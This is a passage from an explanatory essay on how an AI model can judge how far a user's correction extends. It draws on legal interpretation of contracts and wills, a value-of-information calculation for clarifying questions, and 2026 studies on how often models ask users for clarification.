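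Most of the legal reasons apply again when a team shares a correction. Suppose five colleagues use one assistant, and its instruction file says "No bullet points in client documents." One of them wanted to ban all formatting and another wanted to keep headings, so they settled on bullet points. If the model extends the rule to headings because the first colleague didn't want documents to look machine-written, it undoes their compromise. A sixth colleague who joins later has only the words of the rule and needs them to mean what they appear to mean. Asking is also harder, since whoever is typing may not be able to speak for the others. A model should therefore read a team's rule more as a textualist would, and raise real doubts with whoever maintains the file.

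### How courts read contracts and wills

Contracts and wills are closer to a user's correction than statutes are, because they record what particular people wanted. So courts look more closely at what those people meant.

In a 1920 German case, a buyer and a seller agreed on a shipment of "Haakjöringsköd". Both thought this Norwegian word meant whale meat, but it means shark meat. The court held that the contract was for whale meat because both sides had intended that. American contract law follows the same principle. Under section 201 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, a meaning that both parties shared prevails over the words' ordinary meaning. If the parties meant different things, and only one of them had reason to know what the other meant, the other's meaning prevails. An assistant that has seen the draft email has reason to know that "formatting" didn't include paragraph breaks,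 so it couldn't defend removing them by citing the dictionary definition.

Contract law still holds people to their words more strictly than an assistant should, because each party relies on what the other said. In *Frigaliment v. B.N.S.* (1960), a buyer ordered "chicken", expecting young birds for frying, and received older stewing hens. The judge examined the negotiations, trade usage and market prices, then ruled for the seller because the buyer hadn't proved the narrower meaning. An assistant has no money at stake in its reading of "formatting". If the user says "that's not what I meant", the assistant should adopt the user's meaning even if its own reading was reasonable.

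Courts also often read a doubtful contract term against the party that drafted it, especially in insurance. This rule stops companies from profiting from their own vagueness. Users gain nothing from being vague, so it would be a bad rule for corrections.

Wills fit even better, because one person writes them and nobody else has to agree to the wording. An English will that reached court in 1906 read, in full, "All for mother." Its writer called his wife "mother", as fathers sometimes do, and the court gave her everything. English judges call this method sitting in the dead person's armchair, which means learning the person's circumstances and habits of speech at the time of writing. Under California's probate code, technical words in a will normally keep their technical meaning, but not if the person wrote the will alone and didn't know that meaning.

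Courts have been slower to fix a will whose words are clear but leave out a case. Irving Duke wrote a will by hand that left his property to his wife, or to two charities if he and she died at the same moment. The will didn't say who should inherit if she died first. She did, and he died five years later without changing it. In 2015 the California Supreme Court ruled that judges could correct even an unambiguous will, but only on clear and convincing evidence of both the mistake and what the person had intended. The high standard makes sense because relatives have a motive to invent intentions for someone who can't contradict them. A user can contradict the assistant at once, so the assistant can act on weaker evidence.

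### What a question is worth

The earlier comparison weighed applying the correction to a new case against not applying it, but the model can also ask the user. Suppose the user wants a long client proposal, and the model estimates a 60% chance that the user wants it without headings. The user would need 10 minutes to add headings that the model wrongly left out, or 4 minutes to remove headings that it wrongly included.

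| Choice | Expected cost in minutes |
|---|---|
| Keep the headings (stay narrow) | 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 |
| Leave them out (extend the correction) | 0.4 × 10 = 4 |
| Ask, then do as the user says | The cost of the question |

The model should therefore ask if reading and answering the question would cost the user less than 2.4 minutes. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, give the general formula:

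$$V(a \mid h) = \mathbb{E}_{o\mid h,a}\Big[\max_y \mathbb{E}[U(y)\mid h,a,o]\Big] - \max_y \mathbb{E}[U(y)\mid h]$$

Here $h$ is the conversation so far, $a$ a possible question, $o$ the user's answer and $y$ what the model produces, and $U$ measures how good that is for the user. The first term is the best result the model can expect once it has the answer, and the second is the best it can expect without it. In the example these are 0 and −2.4, so the question is worth 2.4 minutes.

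That assumes the user answers correctly. If users in a hurry give the wrong answer one time in ten, whichever answer is right, the expected loss from the model's remaining mistakes is 0.4 × 0.1 × 10 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 4 = 0.64 minutes. The question is then worth 1.76 minutes.

Letting the user correct the result makes a bigger difference. Few people would put headings into a proposal by hand when they could type "put the headings back". If that request takes a minute, and so does asking for the headings to be removed, then leaving them out takes the user 0.4 minutes on average and including them takes 0.6. The model should now extend the correction without asking, because a question would take the user half a minute every time, whereas a guess needs fixing only when it is wrong.

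*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that makes this kind of calculation. It lists what the user might want, simulates the user's answers or corrections, and asks only if the calculation favors asking. When simulated users could correct its answers, it relied on those corrections and needed fewer questions and corrections in total, while the other methods needed more. In a simulated kitchen, where users had unstated preferences such as non-dairy milk, it satisfied 56% to 59% of those preferences after seeing examples of other users, about six points better than always asking, with far fewer questions. The users in these tests were language models, so they didn't get bored or annoyed.

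Relying on later corrections works only if the user can spot the mistake. Anyone can see that a proposal has no headings, but the incomplete answers in Cahyono's experiment seldom showed that anything was missing. Later corrections also don't help with actions that the user can't undo, so the model should ask before those.

### How often models ask

Four studies from 2026 counted how often models ask when a request is unclear. Su and Cardie, in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten older models factual questions with several possible answers. Wen, Dong and colleagues, in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, removed limits such as a time, place or population from research questions, then gave the questions to three agents that write long reports. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, gave models office tasks with a piece of information missing, which a simulated user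 could supply. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration*, models had to work out which piece a partner was telling them to place.

| Study | Model | How often it asked |
|---|---|---|
| Su and Cardie | Ten models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1 | At most about 5% of ambiguous questions |
| Wen and colleagues | Three research agents | 0% to 1.7% of runs |
| Gulati and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | 52% of sessions |
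| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23% of sessions |
| | Gemini 3 Flash | 0% of sessions |
| *Referential Uncertainty* | GPT-5 | 16.7% of turns with images, 23.8% with text |
| | GPT-5.5 | 6.2% with images, 8.8% with text |
| | GPT-4.1 | 3.5% with images, 1.6% with text |

These rates aren't directly comparable, since a session contains many turns. But models doing the same task ask at very different rates, so whether a user gets a question depends heavily on the model. Newer models don't always ask more, as GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 show.

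Models often don't ask for clarification even when they can recognise an ambiguity. When Su and Cardie asked directly whether a question was ambiguous, most of the models recognised 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones, though they also called many clear questions ambiguous. Compared with people, they seldom explained an ambiguity as one of scope, as in "Where did fighting happen in WWI?", where the answer could be a continent or a single battle. Scope ambiguity is the kind closest to uncertainty about how far a correction extends. More reasoning doesn't seem to help, since GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions at higher levels of reasoning effort in tests by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues.

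People don't often ask for clarification either. In a building task that *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) examined, people who received an ambiguous instruction usually picked a reading and went ahead. This is sensible when a partner can correct a misplaced block straight away. With chatbots, though, it is mostly users who keep the conversation on track. In the chat logs that *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025) analyzed, users asked 15.6 times as many follow-up questions as the assistants did.

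Coding agents seem to do somewhat better in real use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. When it stopped by itself, it did so 35% of the time to offer a choice between approaches and 13% of the time to clarify a vague or incomplete request. The company warns that some of these questions may be unnecessary or badly timed.

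### Which questions to ask, and when

*Asking What Matters* (2026) found that results on software tasks often levelled off or got worse as models asked more questions. A model trained to ask relevant questions that users could answer did as well as GPT-5 while asking an average of 3.0 questions, compared with GPT-5's 5.1.

Pranav M R and colleagues got a similar result with real people. They hid some details from descriptions of pictures and rewarded a small model for recovering them by questioning a simulated user. Then 76 people used the original and trained versions to recreate pictures. With the trained version, they got closer to the target while answering 2.81 questions per picture instead of 4.90. The trained model's questions were about 21 words longer, but each picture took an average of 440 seconds instead of 534.

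Choosing which doubts to raise is harder. Testing a correction under several methods of reading works well for finding unclear cases, but it would be a poor way to decide when to ask. *CONTRA* (2026) describes a coding method that generates a question wherever several attempts at a program behave differently, and finds that many of these questions are unnecessary. Models that decide for themselves when to ask often miss necessary questions. The four readings of the email correction gave different results for recipes as well as proposals, but only the proposal deserves a question.

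A user who was thinking only about one email may not have an answer ready. If the assistant asks "Does this apply to all your formal writing?", the user has to invent a policy on the spot and will probably forget something. The question "This proposal has six sections. Do you want headings?" is much easier to answer. The user doesn't need to remember an earlier intention, as a legislator explaining an old vote would, because a new decision is just as good.

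*Observe, Ask, Intervene* (2025), a study of AI agents in video meetings, recommends yes-or-no questions like that one because they take less effort. The image model, by contrast, learned to ask fewer of them. An open question makes sense when the user could want almost anything, but to learn how far a correction extends, the model often needs only a yes or a no.

It also matters when the model asks. Gulati and colleagues gave agents the missing information at different points in a task. When the goal was missing, supplying it 10% of the way through raised the share of short tasks solved in at least one of three attempts from 40% to 78%. Supplying it 70% of the way through made no difference. When GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked questions in the office tasks, the first came about halfway through on average. A late question about headings does less harm because a model can rewrite a proposal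 quickly, but by then the user may already have read the draft.

### What users think of being asked

Users generally seem to like being asked. In the meeting study, nearly all the quieter participants preferred an agent that asked before acting to one that stepped in without asking, even though they had just had to answer its questions. Being asked made them feel more in control and worry less about mistakes.

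But being asked can also make people less careful. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used an assistant for everyday decisions such as buying earbuds or renting a flat. The assistant first asked half of them two questions about their preferences. Those people rated how well they felt understood at 5.4 out of 7, against 4.9 for the others, and only 17% found answering an effort. They also spent less time reading the reply, 55 seconds against 81. When the reply broke one of their stated requirements, they accepted it unchanged 52% of the time, compared with 39% for the others.

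The effect was strongest in the parts the assistant had asked about. People accepted 60% of replies with a mistake in one of those parts, and 43% of replies with a mistake elsewhere. For example, an assistant might ask whether the user wants to install a smart lock without help, recommend a suitable one, and overlook that it arrives a week too late. The replies also followed the preferences people had just given, so some of the effect may come from the better fit rather than the questions. Either way, a user who has just said yes to headings might not notice that one has the wrong client's name, so the assistant should take the most care checking the parts it asked about.

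### Stating a provisional reading

An assistant can also pick a reading, act on it and say so in one line. Above the finished proposal it might write, "I left out headings, as in your client emails. Tell me if you want them back." If the user takes three seconds to read this and a fix takes a minute, the expected time is 0.05 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.45 minutes, slightly less than the half minute a question takes. A silent guess takes an expected 0.4 minutes, but only if the user notices the missing headings and works out why they are missing, both of which the line makes easier.

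In experiments by Wen and colleagues that bear directly on stated readings, agents stated an assumption in 2.6% to 42.9% of runs where the question's limits were missing, depending on the agent and the set of questions. In three of the four conditions, answers with a stated assumption lost more quality than answers that showed no awareness of the gap. The researchers suggest that agents may notice only the worst gaps, which are also the hardest to fill by guessing. The experiments show that stating a guess doesn't make it more accurate. But the researchers scored each report with no user to object, so they didn't test the main benefit of stating a guess, which is that the user can change it.

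The line has to be specific, because a user learns almost nothing from "I've applied your formatting preferences." It should appear only when the assistant applies the correction to a new kind of text, since a notice on every email would be tiresome. If the user replies, the assistant can replace "undecided" in its notes with the answer. Silence is only weak evidence that the user agrees, since the people in Zheng and colleagues' study accepted many flawed replies without comment. The assistant should therefore keep the reading marked as provisional until the user has left it uncorrected several times.
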